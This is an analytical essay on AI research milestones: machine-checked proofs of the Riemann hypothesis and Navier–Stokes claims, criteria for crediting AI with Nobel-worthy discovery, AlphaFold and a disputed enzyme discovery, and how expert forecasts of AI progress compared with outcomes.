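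The checking took about a day, though the Hindustan Times had expected it to take weeks. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the language and the library, endorsed the certificate, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers ran several programs besides Lean's own kernel, including con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. They also worked from an export containing no live code, in case the original files held something malicious.

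Andrew Sutherland of MIT published details of his own checks, which found only the three standard axioms and confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He also tested whether the proof yielded other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, a good way to catch a faulty definition. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the official kernel had accepted every file separately, but two further runs were unfinished as of 22 November. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

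The claims have reached different stages, and early news reports about them quickly went out of date.

| Claim | Announced in 2026 | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Euler blowup with a force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 7 September | Papers and Lean proofs public by 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with a force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Written proof and Lean version public; "apparently" settled, in the Clay Mathematics Institute's word, on 11 September |
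| Navier–Stokes blowup without a force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | 20 November | Paper public, key calculation unreleased on 21 November |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November |
| Riemann hypothesis (Masullo, without AI) | 20 November | Draft still had gaps in early December |

### Hard problems with clear answers

The two completed proofs are stronger evidence of mathematical ability than the examinations, olympiads or workshop papers. The systems could not have memorised the solutions, because none existed, and no lenient marker could have let an error through. Human experts had also failed to solve the problems, which clearly shows how difficult they were.

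The results are weaker evidence of how often machines can solve such problems. OpenAI's agents attempted all six open Millennium problems and solved one, although most of the agents abandoned the other five early. Nobody has reported how many attempts Alpöge made on other problems, or how well a different mathematician would have done with the same model.

A machine solving these problems also avoids some of the hardest parts of research. Someone else chose the problems, and they are stated precisely enough for everyone to recognise an answer. A system working in Lean can have every step checked and try again as often as its budget allows. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on NeurIPS questions had no such check and settled for poor answers. Understanding AI raises the possibility that systems able to solve the toughest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding.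 A newer model might do both, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be evidence that it could plan a wedding.

### The acceptance that flows from understanding

On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". It acknowledged that the prize rules were written when formal verification was far less developed. But the institute still stands by the principles behind them, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the proof will be arduous.

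The rules don't mention understanding, but they direct the institute to consider the articles and conferences that discuss a solution, and mathematicians would have little to discuss if none of them could follow the argument. The December statement also matches the institute's reaction to the Navier–Stokes proof. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute had already hoped for "waves of new human understanding" and described its process as deliberately unhurried.

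Mathematicians disagree about how much is missing when a proof is certainly right but hard to follow. Fefferman was simply thrilled that someone had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thought the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thinks the value lies in understanding the proof. He told Scientific American that a proof people understood would connect branches of mathematics "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

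Tao is more worried about how companies use such problems. He had hoped that AI would serve mathematicians as a microscope serves biologists, but he sees companies producing answers without the insight behind them. They rarely describe the approaches that failed, though dead ends often lead to later discoveries. The Association for Human Mathematics went further and objected to presenting this kind of work as an advance in mathematics at all. Other researchers dismissed the protest as an attempt to guard the profession's territory.

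Tao's criticism is more persuasive, and companies could act on it by publishing their agents' failed attempts. The protesters' view is harder to defend because many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof of it would establish those theorems too, even if nobody enjoyed reading it.

The proof is also becoming easier to read. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that by early December others had cut it from 17 million lines to 300,000, or to 76,000 with extreme compression, and that a few Fields medallists were beginning to understand it. Alpöge had said that his code was full of garbage. He intends to write the argument up properly, and the two-year wait for the prize cannot begin until someone does so and a journal publishes it.

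## Making a discovery worth a Nobel Prize

A scientist who hopes to win a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine has to find a question worth asking, whereas anyone who wants the Clay prize can pick from a published list of problems. The scientist then has to test her answer by experiment or observation.

In *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, the biologist Hiroaki Kitano (2016) proposed building an AI system that could make discoveries worth a Nobel Prize in biomedical science. He thought that human cognitive limits had kept research a cottage industry. In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, Kitano (2021) restated the goal and set a deadline of 2050. The system must be highly autonomous and make a continuous flow of discoveries rather than a single one.

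### Matching scientists or imitating them

Kitano divides the work into two goals. The first is for the machine to do research autonomously and make discoveries at scale. The second is for it to choose its topics strategically and explain to people what it found, how it found it and why that matters. A machine that did both would be roughly comparable to a leading human scientist.

He leaves open whether the AI would also work like a human scientist. It might be indistinguishable from a top scientist, in which case he expects it to pass the Feigenbaum test, or it might make discoveries in a way that no person does. In a talk that AIwire (2020) reported, he stressed imitation and said the Nobel committee would have to give the prize to an AI "without noticing it is an AI system". A year later he suggested that a developer could publish an AI's work under an invented name, much as the unidentified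 inventor of Bitcoin used the name Satoshi Nakamoto.

Fooling the committee would show that an AI could pass for a scientist in print, but it wouldn't make the discovery any more important. Kitano calls the prize a symbolic target. He wants machines to generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, whether or not they look important, whereas human scientists choose the experiments they expect to matter most.

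He gives a good example of what scientists can miss. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory used far too high a concentration of chemicals by mistake, and a thin film formed. Shirakawa worked out how to make the film reliably, and he and two colleagues later developed plastics that conduct electricity, for which they won the chemistry prize in 2000. A sensible scientist would probably never have planned the intern's experiment, but an exhaustive search would have reached it eventually.

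Kitano anticipates the objection that there are too many hypotheses to test. He answers that AI researchers once said much the same about brute force in chess, and were wrong. But he concedes that a hypothesis usually takes more resources to evaluate than a position in a game, and that false alarms add to the work. Suppose a machine generates a million hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Each round of experiments confirms 80% of the true ones and, by chance, 5% of the false ones.

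| Rounds of independent experiments | True hypotheses remaining | False hypotheses remaining |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 999,900 |
| 1 | 80 | 49,995 |
| 2 | 64 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 51 | 125 |
| 4 | 41 | 6 |

The machine needs four rounds and more than a million experiments to produce a list that is mostly true, and by then it has discarded over half of the true hypotheses. If one hypothesis in 100 were true at the start, instead of one in 10,000, two rounds would be enough. Good judgement about which hypotheses are plausible therefore saves even a machine a great deal of work.

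### Seven conditions for crediting a machine

Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, drops the imitation and doesn't require an actual prize. He would consider Kitano's challenge met if a machine made an important discovery that satisfied seven conditions:

1. Novelty: nobody had the main idea before. To check, people must search papers, patents, databases and whatever else the model could read.
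2. Causal contribution: the machine supplied the decisive idea, and without it the discovery would probably not have happened.
3. Documented autonomy: a log shows which decisions the machine made and which people made.
4. Evidence: experiments, observations or a formal proof strongly support the claim.
5. Independent verification: other people reproduce the result or check the proof.
6. Faithful communication: the machine explains the result and its limits, and the explanation fits the evidence.
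7. Repeatability: the machine can do it again on a different problem.

King sensibly treats importance and autonomy as separate questions. By contrast, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, suggest a Nobel-worthy discovery as the benchmark for their highest level of autonomy, at which AI invents new instruments and theories. But a machine could make an important discovery under close supervision, or spend years working unsupervised on trivial problems.

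Adam, a robot built by King and his colleagues, met several of the conditions in 2009. It stored what biologists knew about yeast as logical statements and formed competing hypotheses about which genes were responsible for which enzymes. It then chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, grew the yeast and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. However, Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II*, point out that Adam had very few hypotheses to choose from, because it could test only the available strains of yeast. People still had to move some of the plates. Kitano considers Adam automated but not autonomous, since people had designed the problem and the procedure in detail. Adam's findings were new but fell far short of meriting a Nobel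 Prize.

### AlphaFold and its makers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the order of the amino acids, having learned from proteins whose shapes people had already found by experiment. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

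AlphaFold does well on evidence and independent verification. It was tested in CASP, a contest in which competitors predict protein structures that experimenters have not yet released, so nobody can look up the answers. It also does well on novelty if each predicted structure counts as a finding. Its database covers more than 200 million proteins, and laboratories had worked out the shapes of only a tiny fraction of them.

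AlphaFold does not meet the criterion of causal contribution, because the committee honoured a method of prediction that people devised. People also chose the problem, the training data and the measure of success. This division of labour is clear enough, but it leaves the machine with very little autonomy. King classes AlphaFold as a predictor and says that prediction alone is not scientific autonomy.

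AlphaFold only partly meets the last two conditions. It attaches a confidence estimate to each part of a structure, so biologists know where to be careful, but it doesn't explain why the protein folds that way. It has repeated its success on a huge number of proteins, though always on much the same kind of problem. AlphaFold 3 extended the method to how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA.

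By King's standard, the committee was right to reward AlphaFold's makers rather than the program, just as Ernst Ruska received a physics prize for the electron microscope. AlphaFold still shows that a machine can do an essential part of Nobel-winning work, and biologists who need a protein's shape may not care whether the program that predicted it was autonomous.

### The enzymes that Anthropic credited to Claude

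On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery in which Claude had apparently done much more of the thinking. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes, and narrowed them down to 3,500 and then to 20.

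One AI agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART. The company estimates that the work would take an expert weeks or months. The agents finished it in less than a day, though they used nearly 20,000 hours between them if all of them ran the whole time.

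A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their findings. But Mestre had used Claude regularly for three years, and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. He worries that Anthropic used the drafts to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

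Novelty is the most disputed of King's seven conditions. Anthropic says it knew of no published description of ART. It acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme and claims to have discovered only the pattern beside it, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. Mestre says his group in Copenhagen had found the associated RNA molecules more than a year earlier, and he calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". If he is right, his group discovered ART first but had not published it.

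Who found the pattern first matters for credit, but less for judging what Claude can do. If Claude found it without a hint, it showed the same ability whether or not someone in Copenhagen had already seen the pattern, but it showed much less if it had learned from Mestre's drafts. Nobody has produced evidence that the drafts were in its training data, though outsiders can't inspect that data to rule it out.

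How much the AI contributed to the discovery partly depends on the same question. An agent made the decisive observation in Anthropic's project. But Mestre's group would presumably have published its own work eventually, so biologists would probably have learned of ART without Claude.

The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory work, while the agents decided which leads to pursue. This is probably level 2 on King's autonomy scale of 0 to 5, at which a system combines several research tasks but people control the programme. Anthropic's scientists did not describe their exact prompts, so the documentation falls short of what King asks for.

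The evidence is also preliminary. Anthropic's first experiments suggest that scientists might be able to program ART as they do CRISPR, but nobody knows what ART does in nature. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, finds the results very interesting but says they don't demonstrate gene editing.

Mestre's complaint is also some of the best independent support for the finding, but that support is weaker than it looks because he says both groups analysed data from the same 2022 experiment. King warns against counting ten papers about one dataset as ten independent confirmations.

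Anthropic explained the limits fairly well. It said the system's function was unknown, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding preliminary, though he also spoke of possible uses in gene therapy. King's condition applies to the machine's own explanation, which is harder to judge from a company announcement. Repeatability is untested because ART was the first discovery from Anthropic's new laboratory.

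Even if ART does turn out to edit genes, the history of CRISPR suggests that much work would remain. Japanese researchers noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, but others did not turn the system into an editing tool until 2012. Two of them won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

### Waiting for the experiment

A program can check every step of a proof written in Lean, but to find out what ART does in a cell, biologists have to make the molecules, put them into cells and see what happens. Peter Higgs had to wait even longer for confirmation of the new particle he predicted in 1964. Physicists confirmed it in 2012, after they had built the Large Hadron Collider.

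Robots can shorten part of the wait. Kitano cites an analysis of 1,628 papers that found commercially available robots could carry out 86% to 89% of the experimental procedures. But King notes that in many automated laboratories a technician still loads the plates, replaces the tips and fixes faults. Robots also can't make cells divide faster or show today whether a drug will still be safe in ten years. Adding more agents could lengthen the wait, since a million agents producing hypotheses would create a long queue for the same instruments.

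A failed experiment is also harder to interpret than a failed proof. When Lean rejects a proof, it reports where the problem is. When an experiment contradicts a hypothesis, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the sample may have been contaminated, or the instrument may have been badly calibrated. Scientists often have to run another experiment to find out which, such as repeating the measurement on a material whose properties they already know. An AI that is excellent at mathematics could still be poor at working out why an experiment failed.

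### Why the prize makes a bad forecasting target

Nobel Prizes often come two decades or more after the discovery. Ruska built his microscope in the early 1930s and won in 1986. Peyton Rous discovered a virus that causes cancer in chickens in 1911 and won in 1966. AlphaFold's makers waited only about four years after its breakthrough at CASP in 2020. With a 20-year delay, an AI would have to make its discovery by 2030 for anyone to win a prize for it by 2050. If nobody had won such a prize by 2045, forecasters would learn little from that about what AI could do in 2040.

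A machine also cannot receive the prize. The science prizes go to people, at most three at a time, and the Peace Prize goes to people or organisations. If an AI did all the work, the committee would have to choose between rewarding the people behind it and rewarding nobody. Whether a forecast that "AI will win a Nobel Prize" had come true would then depend on its wording, and some people would say it came true in 2024.

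Forecasters would also have to predict the Nobel committee's taste. Its members compare each discovery with many others that have waited years, and they keep the records secret for 50 years. Einstein's prize singled out his work on the photoelectric effect rather than relativity. A better question is when AI will do Nobel-quality work, which a survey at the AGI-09 conference asked in 2009, although someone would still have to judge the quality.

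### General relativity from a 1911 library

Hassabis has proposed a test that doesn't depend on a prize committee. Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Such a system would have plenty to work with. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and realised in 1907 that a person in free fall doesn't feel her own weight. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc, but he had not yet described gravity as the curvature of space and time. His finished theory, which does, predicts about 1.7 seconds, roughly twice as much.

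The system could also check its answer without a new experiment. Astronomers had known for decades that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. In general relativity, the extra shift per orbit, in radians, is

6π*GM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, and *a* and *e* describe the size and elongation of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ radians, or 43 seconds of arc.

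This makes the test fairer and quicker to mark, but it also makes general relativity an unusually convenient discovery, because someone had already made the crucial measurement. A machine that passed would have shown great theoretical ability, but not that it could devise and carry out the experiments that ART still needs.

King regards tests with a cutoff date as stronger than asking a modern model to rediscover a known law, though he warns that contamination can still happen indirectly. A physics book from 1905 might enter the training data in a later edition with a modern preface. An examiner who asked for a theory in which space is curved would give away the main idea. Examiners who know the answer could also run the system 10,000 times and pick the one run that found it, so the system should have to choose which theory to submit.

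Failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train current models, so a system might fail because it had too little training data.

Researchers have tried easier versions. BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s, found equations to fit data and rediscovered the forms of some well-known laws, but people had already decided which quantities mattered. Kitano mentions work in which a program predicted links between molecules and diseases using only articles published before anyone had discovered the links. Others have trained small language models on text from before the First World War, but none of these models is publicly known to have derived general relativity.

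King thinks an unsolved problem makes the best test, provided people record the question, the information available and their own contributions before anyone knows the answer. Nobody could leak the solution, but in most of natural science the examiners would have to wait for the experiments.

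## Whether the milestones come in order, and how they were forecast

Forecasters who see a machine pass a university examination often expect a degree, a published paper and a doctorate to follow. That is reasonable only if the credentials form a cumulative scale, in which anyone who passes a harder test also passes all the easier ones. School arithmetic comes close, since a child who can do long division can almost always add. A teacher who knows the hardest problem a child can solve can therefore guess how the child would do on the others.

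### Measuring the order

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman devised a measure of how closely a set of results fits such a scale. His coefficient of reproducibility is

1 − (number of errors)/(number of results),

where an error is a result that breaks the order. Researchers customarily ask for at least 0.90. Suppose five invented systems take four tests.

| System | Entrance examination | Degree examinations | Research paper | Prize problem |
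|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| E | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

System B passed three tests, so on a perfect scale it would have passed the three easiest. Instead it failed the research paper and solved the prize problem, so two results are out of order. There are 20 results, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90, which is just high enough.

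Linacre (2000) points out in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* that researchers count errors in different ways. Guttman arranged the table to minimize errors. Changing B's failed paper to a pass would alone restore the order, so by his count there is one error and the coefficient is 0.95.

The coefficient can also be high when the tests barely form a scale. Guessing the more common result for each test, regardless of the order, would be right 15 times out of 20, or 0.75. CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a teaching example, therefore divides the improvement over this baseline by the largest improvement possible. Here that gives (0.90 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.60, which is again the customary minimum for this measure. With only five systems, a single different result could change the conclusion.

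The order of milestones has to hold for individuals as well as for the group. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills* found that infants as a group passed a series of tasks in sequence, but the researchers still had to check whether each child who passed a harder task had also passed the easier ones. Similarly, if 60% of AI systems pass one test and 40% pass another, some of the systems that passed the second may have failed the first.

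Nobody can calculate the coefficient for the real credentials, because no single system has attempted them all. The program that wrote the workshop paper, Nvidia's olympiad system and the version of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis are three separate systems. Many systems take the same benchmarks, however.

### Within a subject and between subjects

Within mathematics, the order of difficulty is fairly similar for people and models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how hard the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, were for models and compared the estimates with difficulty levels that people had assigned. Problems that people rated harder were mostly harder for the models too, with exceptions among the easiest geometry problems.

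*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) paired each hard question with an easier one and measured how often a model that solved the hard question also solved the easier one. GPT-4 did so 92.2% of the time. Newer models may be more consistent.

The order is less reliable when the tasks call for different abilities. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) gave ten models 157 tasks, many of them simulated household chores. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 126, but other models solved 16 that it failed. If the tasks had followed a strict order of difficulty, Astra would have solved every task that any other model solved. Some of those 16 successes may have been luck, and Astra still solved 89% of the tasks that any model solved, so the ranking of the models was still useful.

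It was a poor guide to particular abilities, though. The model Qwen-Max almost matched Astra on spatial reasoning, with 68.9% against 69.4%, but it completed only 36.9% of the planning tasks, compared with Astra's 80.3%. A forecaster using only the spatial scores would have expected the two to plan equally well.

### What is easy for people

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get a computer to match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Minsky had made a similar remark about children's blocks. Moravec argued that sight and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent, so people find seeing easy because they inherit most of what it requires.

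His observation is a loose rule. Researchers seldom write about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other get disproportionate attention.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a more systematic measure in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided cognition into ten abilities based on a leading theory of human intelligence, adapted the tests psychologists use on people, and scored each ability out of ten.

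| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but could not store new memories, a profile that would indicate a neurological disorder in an adult human. The ten-point limit means that a model earns no extra points for being better at mathematics than an educated adult, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised GPT-5's total. That limit makes sense for a measure of versatility, but the equal weights are harder to justify because nobody knows whether hearing matters as much as reasoning.

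Developers have replaced both models, and an agent can now partly make up for a poor memory by keeping notes in a file. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to measure the underlying ability rather than such workarounds, though an employer might be satisfied with the notes.

### Recent failures

Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 consist of visual or physical tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) asks questions that require looking around a picture repeatedly, such as how many separate loops a tangle contains. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, around the time a version of Fable got full marks on the olympiad. None of the six models tested counted the loops correctly in any of the five pictures.

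Stronger models have since done much better on a different test. *TuringSpace* (November 2026) uses interactive puzzles like those that websites set to keep out bots. People solved 94.1% of them, in about 33 seconds each. Astra solved 74.1% overall, but only 52.0% of the puzzles that involved both space and time. Models often solved one version of a puzzle but failed another.

*RoboQuest* (2026) tests physical agents that must search, inspect and try things out before they act. Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol failed most of its episodes. They could reliably perform the necessary movements if someone gave them the hidden information, so most failures came from not looking for it or from drawing the wrong conclusion. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues set to work on machine-learning questions had a similar fault, in that they were good at engineering but explored poorly.

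But the weakness does not extend to all visual tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that Astra has reached human performance in two-dimensional spatial reasoning. Real robots lag further behind, succeeding at only 12% of household tasks according to the 2026 AI Index, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that the order in which machines reach milestones might depend instead on which results can be tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods behind the proof should generalise to anything "you can definitely test". If a program can check answers with little compute, a developer can let a model practise millions of times, however hard people find the task. This explains why a Millennium problem was solved before anyone could show that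 an agent had earned a degree.

It does not explain the tangled loops, which also have a definite answer. Developers may not have trained their models on such pictures. *TuringSpace* provides some support for this, since training in its practice environment brought weaker models closer to the leaders. If so, models' failure on an easy task is weak evidence of how long they will keep failing it.

A pass on a hard mathematical test is good evidence that a system would pass easier ones in mathematics, and some evidence that it can do other work with checkable answers, such as programming. It is weak evidence that the system can notice what is missing from a scene, remember what happened last week or choose a sensible experiment, which people would take for granted in a human professor of mathematics.

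### What experts expected

In March 2009, Ben Goertzel, who later proposed the robot college student, and two colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on building machines with general intelligence. They asked when AI would do as well as a third-grade pupil (aged about eight), pass the Turing test, do Nobel-quality science and surpass people altogether.

In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) were surprised that the experts disagreed about the order of the milestones, though all agreed that superhuman ability would not come before the others. One expert thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test must also hide its mental superiority. Another added that it would have to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third expected machines to pass third-grade examinations first, through advances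 in language processing, "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

That last expert described the next 15 years fairly well. Language models learned to imitate human quirks from human writing, so the faking turned out to be easy, despite the ingenious argument about the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges who talked for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

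The median expert at AGI-09 gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Whether 2040 was too late depends on the version of the test. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, participants who asked were told to think of an hour-long conversation, since a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one.

The experts also thought $100 billion of funding would bring the dates forward by only a few years, and some expected it to slow research down. This now looks like their worst judgement, because companies have improved language models largely by spending far more on computing. Because of a typing error, some of the experts were asked about $1 billion instead.

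Larger surveys followed. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked 296 researchers many of the same questions, mostly in 2019. Between the two surveys, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel fell from 2059 to 2034. The date for machines that could do almost all human work changed only from 2058 to 2060. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the corresponding date fell from 2060 to 2047.

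These dates are less precise than they look. Grace and colleagues' own paper gives 2049 rather than 2059 for the bestseller, probably because Zhang and colleagues combined the same answers differently. How the question was asked matters even more. Researchers who named the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90% gave timelines 57% shorter than those who named the probability for given years.

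In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a fellow safety researcher who expected smoother progress, compared their odds that an AI could win a gold medal at the IMO by 2025. Christiano said less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. The following year, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same question to a panel. Its AI experts gave a median of 8.6%, while its superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave 2.3%.

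### Forecasts against outcomes

| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Turing test | 50% by 2040 | Five-minute version passed in 2025; hour-long version unresolved |
| 2009 | Nobel-quality science | By 2029, according to seven of the 21 experts | Unresolved |
| 2016 | Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 50% by about 2022 | Missed the date |
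| 2016 | High-school essay worth a high grade | 50% by 2026 | Early, by 2024 at the latest |
| 2016 | Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates | 50% by about 2050 | About 25 years early, on DeepSeek's figures |
| 2016 | Routinely finding and proving theorems fit for top journals | 50% by about 2060 | Unresolved |
| 2016 and 2019 | Bestselling novel | 50% by 2059, then by 2034 | Unresolved |
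| 2021 | IMO gold by 2025 | Christiano under 8%, Yudkowsky over 16% | Happened in July 2025 |
| 2022 | IMO gold by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, AI experts 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 | About nine years early |

The figure of seven experts comes from destinyland's Slashdot post *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*. The Putnam entry relies on a November 2025 report by the Chinese company DeepSeek that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper. The best student scored 90. The model took the paper after the contest.

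The theorem question is unresolved because it requires a machine to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, but people had already posed those problems.

The Riemann forecast comes second-hand from Yudkowsky, who said that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". If so, they had not expected much from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October of a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regard as a stepping stone to the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called even that a "colossal shock".

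Most of the misses in the table are forecasts that were too late, partly because in 2026 nobody can show that a forecast of 2050 was too early. Forecasts whose dates have arrived are a fairer test, and their record is mixed. Essays came sooner than researchers expected and laundry came later, which is consistent with Moravec's paradox.

The large forecasting errors are concentrated in mathematics. The errors on the Putnam, the olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis are closer to one mistake than to three, because a forecaster who underestimated how well models would learn to write proofs would have got all of them wrong.

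The olympiad result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's, but it does not show that he is the better forecaster. He gave the event about twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had thought their views equally plausible should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. The same comparison with the superforecasters favours him by about seven to one. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem by 2025, and neither gold-scoring system solved it.

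### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a more general test. Their bet, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

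They meant four of the tasks to be possible for ordinary adults, two to need an expert, and four to be hard even for the most able people alive. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because advances in hardware are hard to predict. The judges have apparently not ruled on any task yet, so the right-hand column is an estimate from public evidence.

| Task | Position in early December 2026 |
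|---|---|
| Watch a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | Plausible, but unproven |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably feasible |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Plausible if the system checks its sources |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Uncertain, because "almost any" is demanding |
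| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably feasible, since software can look up each case |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Uncertain; the length is no longer the obstacle |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | No accepted example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No accepted example |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | No accepted example; the enzyme system ART is still preliminary |
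| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | Probably feasible |

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. That counts against the Riemann proof, which Alpöge steered, even if the judges treated mathematics as science.

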